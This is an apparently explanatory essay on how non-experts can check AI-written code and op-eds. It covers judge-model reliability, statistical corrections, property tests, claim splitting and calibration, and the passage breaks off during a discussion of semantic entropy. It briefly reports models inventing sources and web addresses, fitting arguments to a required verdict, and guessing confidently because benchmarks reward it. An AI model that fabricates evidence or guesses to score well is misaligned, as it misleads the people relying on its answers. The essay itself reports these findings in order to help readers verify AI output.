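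Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Leniency averaged 81% with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, while accuracy hardly changed. At those rates, a judge that makes 21 mistakes in 600 would accept 17 wrong answers with the minimal prompt and 11 with the detailed one. The choice of model mattered even more. On 124 items where nearly all the judges agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because a related model wrote the answers, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

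The 96.5% average accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because for most items Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own verdict as correct. They did this whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed. On 429 items all the judges agreed, so they were all scored as right, even if they had all made the same mistake. All the recorded mistakes were on the other 171 items, where average accuracy works out to about 88%.

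### Steady verdicts and correct ones

One way to test a judge is to give it the same answer again and see whether the score changes. Tiwari (2026) did this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* with two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

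Nine people scored the same answers and agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97. This may be because GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, wrote the answers, and many were probably plainly bad. The judges' scores had correlations of only 0.28 (LLaMA) and 0.34 (Qwen) with the human average, and they were about 23 and 10 points too high. Better judges would match people more closely, so the low correlations are poor evidence about current models. But having a judge score the same answer repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time.

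Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present software that changes an answer in ways that shouldn't affect its grade and checks whether the judge gives the expected verdict. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model, with four sets of material. The set most like op-eds consists of argumentative essays by school pupils, marked from 1 to 6. The judges gave the expected mark to the following shares of essays, on average:

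| Change to the essay | Expected mark given |
|---|---|
| None (graded again as it was) | 38% |
| Layout only, such as blank lines or indents | 35% to 53% |
| Longer, same content | 43% |
| Shorter, same content | 48% |
| Reworded, same meaning | 60% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording do. The essay results don't support this well, because the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays. Each test also used only ten essays, so one essay moves a judge's result by ten percentage points.

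The judges' marks more likely differed from the expected marks from the start. On the unchanged essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks correlated at 0.94 with the expected ones but were off by 0.9 points on average. It ranked the essays nearly correctly but used the scale differently. If that holds for op-eds, a judge's choice between two drafts deserves more trust than a score such as 5 out of 6.

The judges did better on yes-or-no verdicts about harmful content, though none was reliable across all the material. Paying more didn't help much. The Llama model was often the most accurate, and it cost a small fraction of what the others did.

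### Specialist work, with and without an answer key

A reference answer makes grading easier by turning it into comparison. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open-source judges on five sets of answer pairs. Without a reference, the judges picked the right answer 71% to 72% of the time, depending on the prompt. One method of supplying a reference raised this to 77.7%.

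A language model can grade superficially even when it has a reference answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro both used reference answers to decide whether answers to open exam questions were correct. Agreement between the experts and the model was substantial but far from perfect (kappa 0.649). The experts concentrated on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference and often missed errors of context.

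The same habit would be worse with an op-ed. A judge that compared a draft on rent control with a reference essay might mark it down for making a different argument. A non-expert also wouldn't need to ask a model if she already had an answer she trusted.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the planning of scientific experiments, a task without an answer key. A model judge's scores for individual plans correlated at 0.41 and 0.54 with those of two experts, whose own scores correlated at 0.73 with each other. With only 60 plans, the margins of error overlap, but the judge was probably a worse substitute for an expert than a second expert would have been.

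*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) offers only weak evidence to the contrary. Its model judge compared ten pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. That is barely above the 50% expected by chance, so exceeding it is a low standard. The judge also matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs, which is better evidence, but with so few pairs, another sample could easily give six or ten.

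### Panels of judges

Using several models as judges may sometimes be more reliable than using one. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the panel agreed more closely with human judgment, showed less preference for its own text and cost less. In their own tests, averaging three different models brought ratings of how toxic or how positive a sentence was about 35% closer to the human average. Dev and colleagues found no gain from panels when models judged records of AI agents' actions. Their best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as each of the two best single judges.

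Both results make sense, because a panel removes only mistakes that its members don't share. If three models each overrate long answers, the panel will overrate them too.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, weight the judges by how consistent they are. They start from the same kind of formula that leaderboards use and give each judge its own number, σ:

chance that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/σ))

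Here a and b are the qualities of the two texts, which are the same for all judges. A judge with a small σ has clear preferences that fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences fit no ranking, so it gets a large σ and has less influence. The computer estimates the qualities and every judge's σ together from the verdicts, without human labels.

In a test on news summaries with eight small models as judges, simple averaging gave a correlation of 0.452 with human rankings. Fitting a single ranking raised it to 0.494, and weighting the judges raised it to 0.505. The best single judge reached 0.504 when its verdicts were fitted to a ranking in the same way. The weighted panel therefore did about as well as its best member, but nobody could have known for sure which member that was without human labels. The σ values are a good clue, since consistent judges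 tended to be more accurate.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a biased but consistent majority from a correct minority. Models may well share a bias, because developers train many of them on similar data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. In one of its comparisons, five model judges were close to human raters on the quality of the work but clearly differed from them on subjective criteria. Much of what an editor wants from an op-ed is subjective.

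### Correcting a pass rate with trusted labels

A judge with known error rates can be useful even if those rates are high. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 factual claims from op-eds and passes 80% of them. To find out how accurate that figure is, a fact-checker labels some of the claims true or false and compares her labels with the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. In the earlier formula for an imperfect check, sensitivity is a and specificity is 1 − b, where b is the false acceptance rate.

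The claims that pass are a mixture of true and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60, the true rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. Its estimate of 80% was too high because the judge passed 40% of the false claims. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

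With these error rates, the judge's raw pass rate overstates the share of true claims when that share is below 89% and understates it above that. It also understates differences between models. If a new model's claims are true ten percentage points more often, the judge's pass rate rises by only 5.5 points.

The correction applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which claims are false. About 109 of the 800 claims that the judge passed are false, so someone who picks one to print still has a 14% chance of printing a false claim.

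Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and they are rough when there are few labels. If the fact-checker labels 20 true and 20 false claims, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval for the corrected true rate of 57% to almost 100%, which is nearly useless. With 100 of each, the interval is 64% to 82%. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but that case is easy because the corrected true rate is zero.

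If the fact-checker can label only 200 of the 1,000 claims, the publisher could instead choose those 200 at random and ignore the judge. That would give an interval about 12 points wide, compared with 18 for the corrected judge. A judge is worth correcting only if it is accurate enough. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

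The corrected judge lets the publisher reuse the same labels for later batches. If only half of next month's claims are true, the judge will pass 67.5% of them, and the formula will correctly return 50%. This works as long as the judge still passes 95% of true claims and rejects 60% of false ones.

The formula fails if the new mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose half of next month's claims are true, but the judge now rejects only 40% of the false ones. It passes 77.5% of all claims, and the formula, still using the old specificity, estimates that 68% are true instead of 50%. Nothing in the judge's output would reveal the error. This could happen when a publisher moves from local news to monetary policy, or when a new model writes the op-eds and its false claims are more plausible. The only protection is to label a fresh sample from the new material.

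Labels from specialists are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer doctors and proposes a way to get more from each label by choosing which items the experts see. The method draws 20 random sets of items and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement across the whole collection. Experts then label only that set. This reduced the error in estimates of a judge's agreement with people by an average of 18.7% and saved about a third of the labels. The method depends on the models' disagreements being a fair guide to where the judge and the experts would disagree.

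### Screening judges without any labels

Like most non-experts, DeShong and colleagues had no trusted labels when they built a model to coach dental hygiene students, so they screened the judges in stages before asking an expert for help. They first decided which qualities a judge could reasonably score. Then they looked for missing, impossible or constant scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, and tested for favouritism. Finally, they checked whether the choice between two versions of the coach depended on which judge scored them.

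Two local judges passed the screening. On six of seven measures, their agreement with the commercial judges was statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. None of the judges met the criterion for favouring models from its own family. The screening also showed that some of the coach's answers had been cut off, which was not visible in the average scores.

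Someone with no dental knowledge can use these checks to rule out a judge that leaves scores blank, reverses its verdict when the answers change places or gives everything full marks. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence that a judge grades well. All five judges may share a misconception about gum disease, and a test that finds no difference between judges doesn't show that they are equally good. DeShong and colleagues say that only independent grading by experts can show whether the scores are right, which they have not yet done.

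Planting an error is closer to a real test of accuracy, because whoever plants it knows the correct verdict. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to reverse the correct verdict, then checked whether the judges reversed theirs. On two sets of yes-or-no questions about harmful content, the judges gave the new verdict 50% and 63% of the time on average. These samples were also tiny, and the model may have written some of the reversals badly. Planted errors may also be more obvious than the ones a model makes by itself, so a judge that catches them all could still miss many natural ones.

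In the dental study, one commercial judge repeatedly flagged hallucinations in the coach's answers that none of the other four judges flagged. These may have been false alarms or real errors that the others missed, and we can't tell which from the other judges' scores.

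## What can a reader without expertise check directly?

Without help from an expert or a second model, a reader who can't code can run a program to see what it does, and one who has never studied housing can look up whether an official said what an op-ed quotes.

### Running the program

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of researchers' accounts of using AI for programming mentioned running the code to check it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by another person. But a program that runs once without crashing can still be wrong. Most of the failed contest programs that Jha and Jha examined ran normally and printed a wrong answer.

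A reader can usefully test a program by running it on inputs whose correct answer she already knows. Inputs at the edge of what the program should handle, such as an empty list, a single entry, two identical entries, or a number below zero, are the most likely to expose a mistake. If she wants a script that renames her holiday photos by date, she can copy a dozen photos into a spare folder, including one with no date and two taken in the same second, run the script there and count the files. If there are now eleven, the script has overwritten a photo.

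"The number of files stays the same" is a property, a statement that must hold for every input. She can check it without knowing the right name for any photo. A property-based test checks a property on many generated inputs. It requires the property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle that decides whether each output is acceptable (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, 2026). The technique is at least as old as QuickCheck, a tool from 2000 that *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) cites.

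Models can write these tests too. Naziri and colleagues used two AI systems to test ten large programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of them, and another 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed. The method finds real faults even in mature software, though many of its reports remain unconfirmed.

A lot depends on which properties the tester picks. Take the faulty program for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers, which returns 0 when every number is negative. Here are three properties that a correct program must have:

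- Reversing the list leaves the answer unchanged.
- Doubling every number doubles the answer.
- The answer is at least as large as the largest number in the list.

The faulty program satisfies all three properties on every list. Its wrong answer of 0 stays the same when the list is reversed, is still 0 when doubled, and is larger than any negative number. A fourth property, that the answer for a list of one number is that number, exposes the fault when the number is negative.

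### Comparing it with a slow program

A reader who can't think of the right property can use a second program that is too slow for real work but simple enough to trust. For the largest-sum problem, it adds up every possible run and picks the largest total:

```python
import random

def slow_largest_sum(numbers):
    totals = []
    for start in range(len(numbers)):
        for end in range(start + 1, len(numbers) + 1):
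            totals.append(sum(numbers[start:end]))
    return max(totals)

for test in range(100):
    numbers = [random.randint(-5, 5) for _ in range(3)]
    if largest_sum(numbers) != slow_largest_sum(numbers):
        print(numbers, largest_sum(numbers), slow_largest_sum(numbers))
```

The last four lines make 100 random lists of three whole numbers from −5 to 5 and print any list on which the two programs disagree. A list of three numbers has only six runs, so the reader can work out the right answer by hand.

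The faulty program fails when all three numbers are negative. Five of the eleven possible values are negative, so this happens with probability (5/11)³, or 9.4%. The chance that 100 tests all miss the fault is (1 − 0.094)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 19,000. The lists have to be short because long random lists are almost never entirely negative.

A non-programmer would have to ask a model for the slow program, preferably in a new conversation that contains only the problem. This can work even when the model can't solve the problem properly. *ALGO* (2023) had a model write the most straightforward solution, which searches through all the combinations. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a contest problem about whether two rows of up to 200,000 cards, some of them wild cards, can be rearranged to match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve it directly. Its exhaustive program was too slow for more than about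 ten cards, but it gave correct answers for smaller numbers, which was enough to test other programs.

The slow program can also be wrong, or the generator can produce inputs that the problem doesn't allow, as *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) points out. The two programs may then disagree even though the fast one is right, which the reader can usually settle by working through the printed list herself. A mistake that both programs share is worse because nothing gets printed. If the slow program also allowed an empty run, it would return 0 for −3, −1, −2, and the two would agree on every list.

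### What these tests miss

Both programs may solve a problem the reader didn't mean to pose. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to find her best stretch of trading and asks for the largest total profit over consecutive days. If she meant stretches of at least a week, a correct program may still return a single good Saturday, and every random test will pass. She is more likely to catch this kind of mistake by looking at results from her own sales records.

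Random tests also use ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for unusual ones. Tests can check security properties too. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) gives the example that no database command built from a user's input contains unescaped special characters, which could let the user run their own commands. But a non-expert would have to know about this attack before asking for the test. A non-expert's own tests aren't enough for a program that will be online or handle other people's data.

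Third, tests can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. If a booking program fails only on 29 February, 100 random dates will miss the fault about 93% of the time, while a person who thinks to test that date will find it in one try.

### Splitting an op-ed into parts

An op-ed can't be run, but a reader can take it apart. Here is an invented paragraph about an invented city:

> Since Harwick capped rents in 2019, the number of homes to let has fallen by 12%. The city's own housing director calls the cap "a slow leak". The cap is driving landlords out. A city owes more to families looking for a home than to those who already have one.

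It contains five parts:

| Part | Kind | How to check it | Can a non-expert settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick capped rents in 2019 | Factual claim | Find the council's decision | Yes |
| Homes to let have since fallen by 12% | Factual claim | Find the official count, and see what it includes and which years it compares | Usually |
| The housing director calls the cap "a slow leak" | Quotation | Find the original and read the sentences around it | Yes, if it is public |
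| The cap is driving landlords out | Inference | Look for other causes, and for similar cities without a cap | No, but she may find a gap |
| The city owes more to families still looking | Value judgement | Ask whether the conclusion depends on it | No, evidence can't settle it |

The quotation needs one check that the director called the cap a slow leak and another that the description is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculation.

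Splitting a sentence into separate claims can easily change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests two tests for a good split. Every extracted claim must be true if the text is true, and the claims together must cover everything verifiable in the text. "The cap reduced the number of homes to let by 12%" fails the first test, because the original sentence says only that the fall came after the cap.

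A non-expert gets stuck on the inference. She can notice that a 12% fall might have happened without the cap, perhaps because interest rates rose, and that if landlords sold to their tenants, there would be fewer homes to let without anyone losing a home. But she can't work out how much of the fall the cap caused.

### How well claim-by-claim checking works

People who check claims for a living often disagree about them. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging claims in AI-written news had an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ on how many states have to say so to count as "most".

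Experts can miss many errors, even in their own fields. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check reports that AI agents had written on questions from the specialists' fields. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 in which they had planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, which implies that they accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, though the specialists didn't know that most of these claims were false.

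Groups of ordinary people can do better than these figures. *CoVer* (2026) cites evidence that community fact-checking, such as the notes users write on the social network X, can be as accurate as expert judgments. But the process is slow, organised groups can manipulate the ratings, and a reader with one draft op-ed has no such community to ask.

Software can compare a claim with a source in seconds. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that might support it. The checker's balanced accuracy was 79.5%, about level with the best published system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Scores ranged from 60% to 91% across the eleven sets of claims.

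When used alone, two commercial models from the system each accepted about 89% of supported claims but also 33% of unsupported ones. If 90% of the claims in a draft have support, keeping only those that one of these models accepts would raise that share to about 96%.

The checker in that test already had the right document, and finding it is a separate problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on rating political claims using the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Ordinary models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that gives each of the six ratings equal weight. The best model scored 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

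DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information. But each summary they gave the models ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models could copy the answer. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim being checked. A new claim in an op-ed may have no such article. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably search better.

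Models that search and read whole documents have done well on harder material. Huang and colleagues built a checking agent on GPT-5 that was right on 87.2% of claims from research reports, while four older methods that match claims to short snippets scored 52% to 59%. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because experts had used its arguments to help revise the labels that decided the scores.

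When a model flags a claim as false, the flag is often worth reading even if it turns out to be wrong. For *NewsBench*, a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had marked false and experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

### Checking a sample

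A reader can check every factual claim in one op-ed. For a long report, or a year's worth of op-eds from the same model, she can check a sample. If a share e of the claims is false, the chance that 30 randomly chosen claims are all true is

(1 − e)³⁰.

If 10% of the claims in a text are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 4.2% chance of containing no errors. So a reader who checks 30 random claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 10%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so it falls to about 5% after 60 claims without an error and to about 1% after 300.

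Even if a sample of 30 claims contains no errors, a report with 200 claims could contain nearly 20 false ones. If one of the 30 is false, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 15%. If the reader finds no errors but would catch only two-thirds of the false claims she checks, the limit is about 14%.

The calculation works only if every claim has the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose a report has 140 claims that are easy to look up, all true, and 60 difficult ones, half of them false, so 15% of its claims are false. A reader who checks only the easy claims will find no errors, but a random sample of 30 would include at least one false claim more than 99% of the time. She should number the claims, have a computer pick which to check at random, and not swap a difficult claim for an easier one.

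A reader also needs to check more than a handful of answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the best chatbots answered about 95% of questions about recent news correctly, and warns that this accuracy invites trust. At that rate, someone who checks 13 answers has about an even chance of finding no errors.

Random samples measure how common errors are, but are inefficient for finding the worst ones. To focus on serious errors, Huang and colleagues picked claims that looked important or risky. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in their test set were unsupported. That is a good reason to check such claims first, but the figure overstates the error rate of the reports as a whole if risky claims are wrong more often than others.

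### One hour with an expert

Building the *DeepFact* benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim over several rounds of checking. At that pace, an expert can check two difficult claims in an hour. A reader who can pay for an hour of expert time should do the simple checks herself first and bring the expert the claims that remain. In the Harwick paragraph, that is the inference about landlords.

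The reader should also bring the expert the evidence. When Huang and colleagues showed the specialists an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three. Some of this gain may come from seeing the same reports again. But when a specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer about one time in six. So it seems sensible to ask for the expert's opinion before showing her the model's verdicts and reasons.

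The expert could spend the first ten minutes of the hour reading the op-ed and naming anything important it leaves out, since omissions are hard for an outsider to notice. She could spend the next forty on the one or two inferences the conclusion depends on, and the last ten checking a few random claims that the reader has already accepted. Even one error among those claims would suggest that the reader's own checks are too weak.

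An expert can often help more by writing tests for a program than by reading its code. In an hour, a programmer can list the boundary cases and properties to test, and the reader can rerun the tests each time the model changes the program. If strangers can reach the program over the internet, the expert should spend that hour on its security instead.

### Asking for work that is easier to check

A reader can also ask the model for intermediate steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people look for planted errors in solutions to school maths problems. Participants were right 73.5% of the time with ordinary written steps, and 85.6% of the time, and slightly faster, with the same steps shown as an interactive diagram. The experiment shows that people miss many errors in simple arithmetic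 even when every step is visible. Because everyone saw steps of some kind, it doesn't show how much steps help compared with a bare answer.

Steps help less when the reader can't judge them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals read plain-language accounts of an AI's data analyses. Virk and Liu warned them repeatedly about mistakes and offered a bonus for finding them. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people who read the account in ordinary prose noticed, compared with eight of the nine who read it in separate steps.

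The layout made little difference to how often people noticed most other flaws. They were better at spotting errors on the page than omissions. When the AI looked for ways to increase sales, it never considered spending above past levels. None of the first ten participants caught this, although doing so takes no technical knowledge. A reader could write down what she expects an analysis to cover before she looks at it.

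A reader can ask for an op-ed's sources, but a working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the claim is true. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. When GPT-5.4 did more searching, its support rate fell from 79% to 17%. These support rates may be too low, because a language model did the judging and a citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it.

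Some links lead nowhere because the model invented them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.7% of the web addresses from two research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The professionals interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* had seen the same problem, and one said that models make up arguments and addresses to fit the verdict they are supposed to defend.

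The main objection to asking a model for support is that a model that can produce a convincing false claim can also produce convincing false evidence for it. This objection is strong if the reader only looks at the footnotes, but much weaker if the reader opens them, because the model doesn't control what an official website says. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked an answer's citations trusted it less. When the citations were random, people who checked them trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

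A reader can open the source and check both that the number is there and that it refers to the same thing. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether the number appeared somewhere would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. In the Harwick example, the reader might find "12%" in the city's report and see that it refers to new tenancies rather than homes to let.

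The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as false because its source is hard to find. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict automatic checker. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable to the right result, but so were most of the claims it failed to certify.

Sources can also be accurate but one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI search tools often gave confident, one-sided answers to debated questions. Checking every source in such an answer won't show a reader which studies it left out.

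Formal proofs are the hardest kind of support to fake. The model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The reader doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the model, but she does have to know that it proves the right statement. For the largest-sum program, someone might ask for a proof that the answer is at least as large as the sum of every run. Even the faulty program has a valid proof of this, since 0 is larger than any negative sum. The statement also has to require that the answer be the sum of some run in the list, and a proof checker won't detect that this requirement is missing.

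## Do confidence, agreement and track record show which answers to trust?

A reader can't check some claims herself, such as whether the rent cap drove landlords out of Harwick, so she has to decide whether to trust the source. People had this problem with human experts long before language models. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can justifiably choose between two experts who disagree without becoming an expert herself.

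### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether it is true. She usually can't tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion either. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
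3. assessments by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

A layperson can use two experts' arguments to judge which of them to trust, even without following the arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. When a language model gives quick, smooth replies, they are hardly any evidence that it knows the subject.

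A model's closest equivalent to a credential is a benchmark score or a pass in a professional exam. A medical degree means that other doctors watched someone work for years and judged her competent. A benchmark score is a track record instead, because it covers only the benchmark's questions.

To illustrate how financial interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model earns no fee, but its training may have rewarded answers that people liked over answers that were right. A layperson can allow for a bias that only one of two experts has. Comparing two models rarely helps in this way, because developers train them similarly and both may well have the same bias.

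That leaves agreement and track record, and Goldman thinks track record may be the layperson's best evidence. Users also judge answers by how sure the model sounds, which isn't on his list.

### How sure the model sounds

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, a calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence.

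For a model's confidence to be useful, it has to be calibrated and also higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly could claim to be 60% sure of every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't tell which answers to trust.

Most answers come without a confidence score, so the user can judge the model's confidence only from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models that anyone can download 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. One incomplete question, for example, asked which tribe "this chief" led without naming the chief. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

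The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But discarding every hedged answer would only have reduced the error rate from about 44% to 40%. Those error rates are high partly because half of the questions deliberately left out a detail. On those questions, the models asked for the detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly answered as if nothing were missing, and they hedged their wrong answers about as rarely as on complete questions.

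A user can instead ask the model for a probability. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models how likely various statements about current events, science and politics were to turn out true. He scored the models' answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A model that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 0.5 every time always scores 0.25.

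On the first 208 statements, the best model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Brier score of 0.273 (lower is better). Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The model favored the correct outcome on 63.5% of the statements, and it would have scored about 0.232 if it had claimed to be 63.5% sure each time, so its stated probabilities were too extreme. The models couldn't search the web, and forecasting is harder than recalling facts, so stated confidence may be more useful for ordinary questions.

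A model can also be wrongly confident that a job is finished. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, stopped improving its answer to Anthropic's hiring test because it assumed a limit that didn't exist.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this overconfidence to how developers grade models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

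Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the capital of France, appear often in the training text. Others, such as the birthday of someone with a single published obituary, may appear only once, and a model can't work out a birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong right after this stage will be at least about the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives wrong. So even without looking anything up, a reader has some reason to be more suspicious of an obscure detail than of a famous one.

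Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. Any chance of being right, however small, makes guessing the higher-scoring choice on average. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to decide which models to release and how to improve them.

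The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

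The proposed remedy is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points per mistake makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

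Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty for mistakes rose, but not nearly enough. When the rules were equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a mistake, all four scored lower than if they had declined every question. A model told to answer only if it is at least 90% sure will probably guess less, but fewer than 90% of the answers it does give may be right.

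The argument shows that benchmarks give models an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in everyday use comes from that incentive. Developers can also resist it to some extent. Even when no penalty for wrong answers was mentioned, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the SimpleQA questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%.

### Asking the same model again

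A user can ask a model the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and see whether the answers agree, rather than rely on the model's stated confidence. When a model lacks the knowledge and invents something, its answers tend to be arbitrary and contradict one another, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains.

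Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The user first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as the same answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

−Σ p log p,

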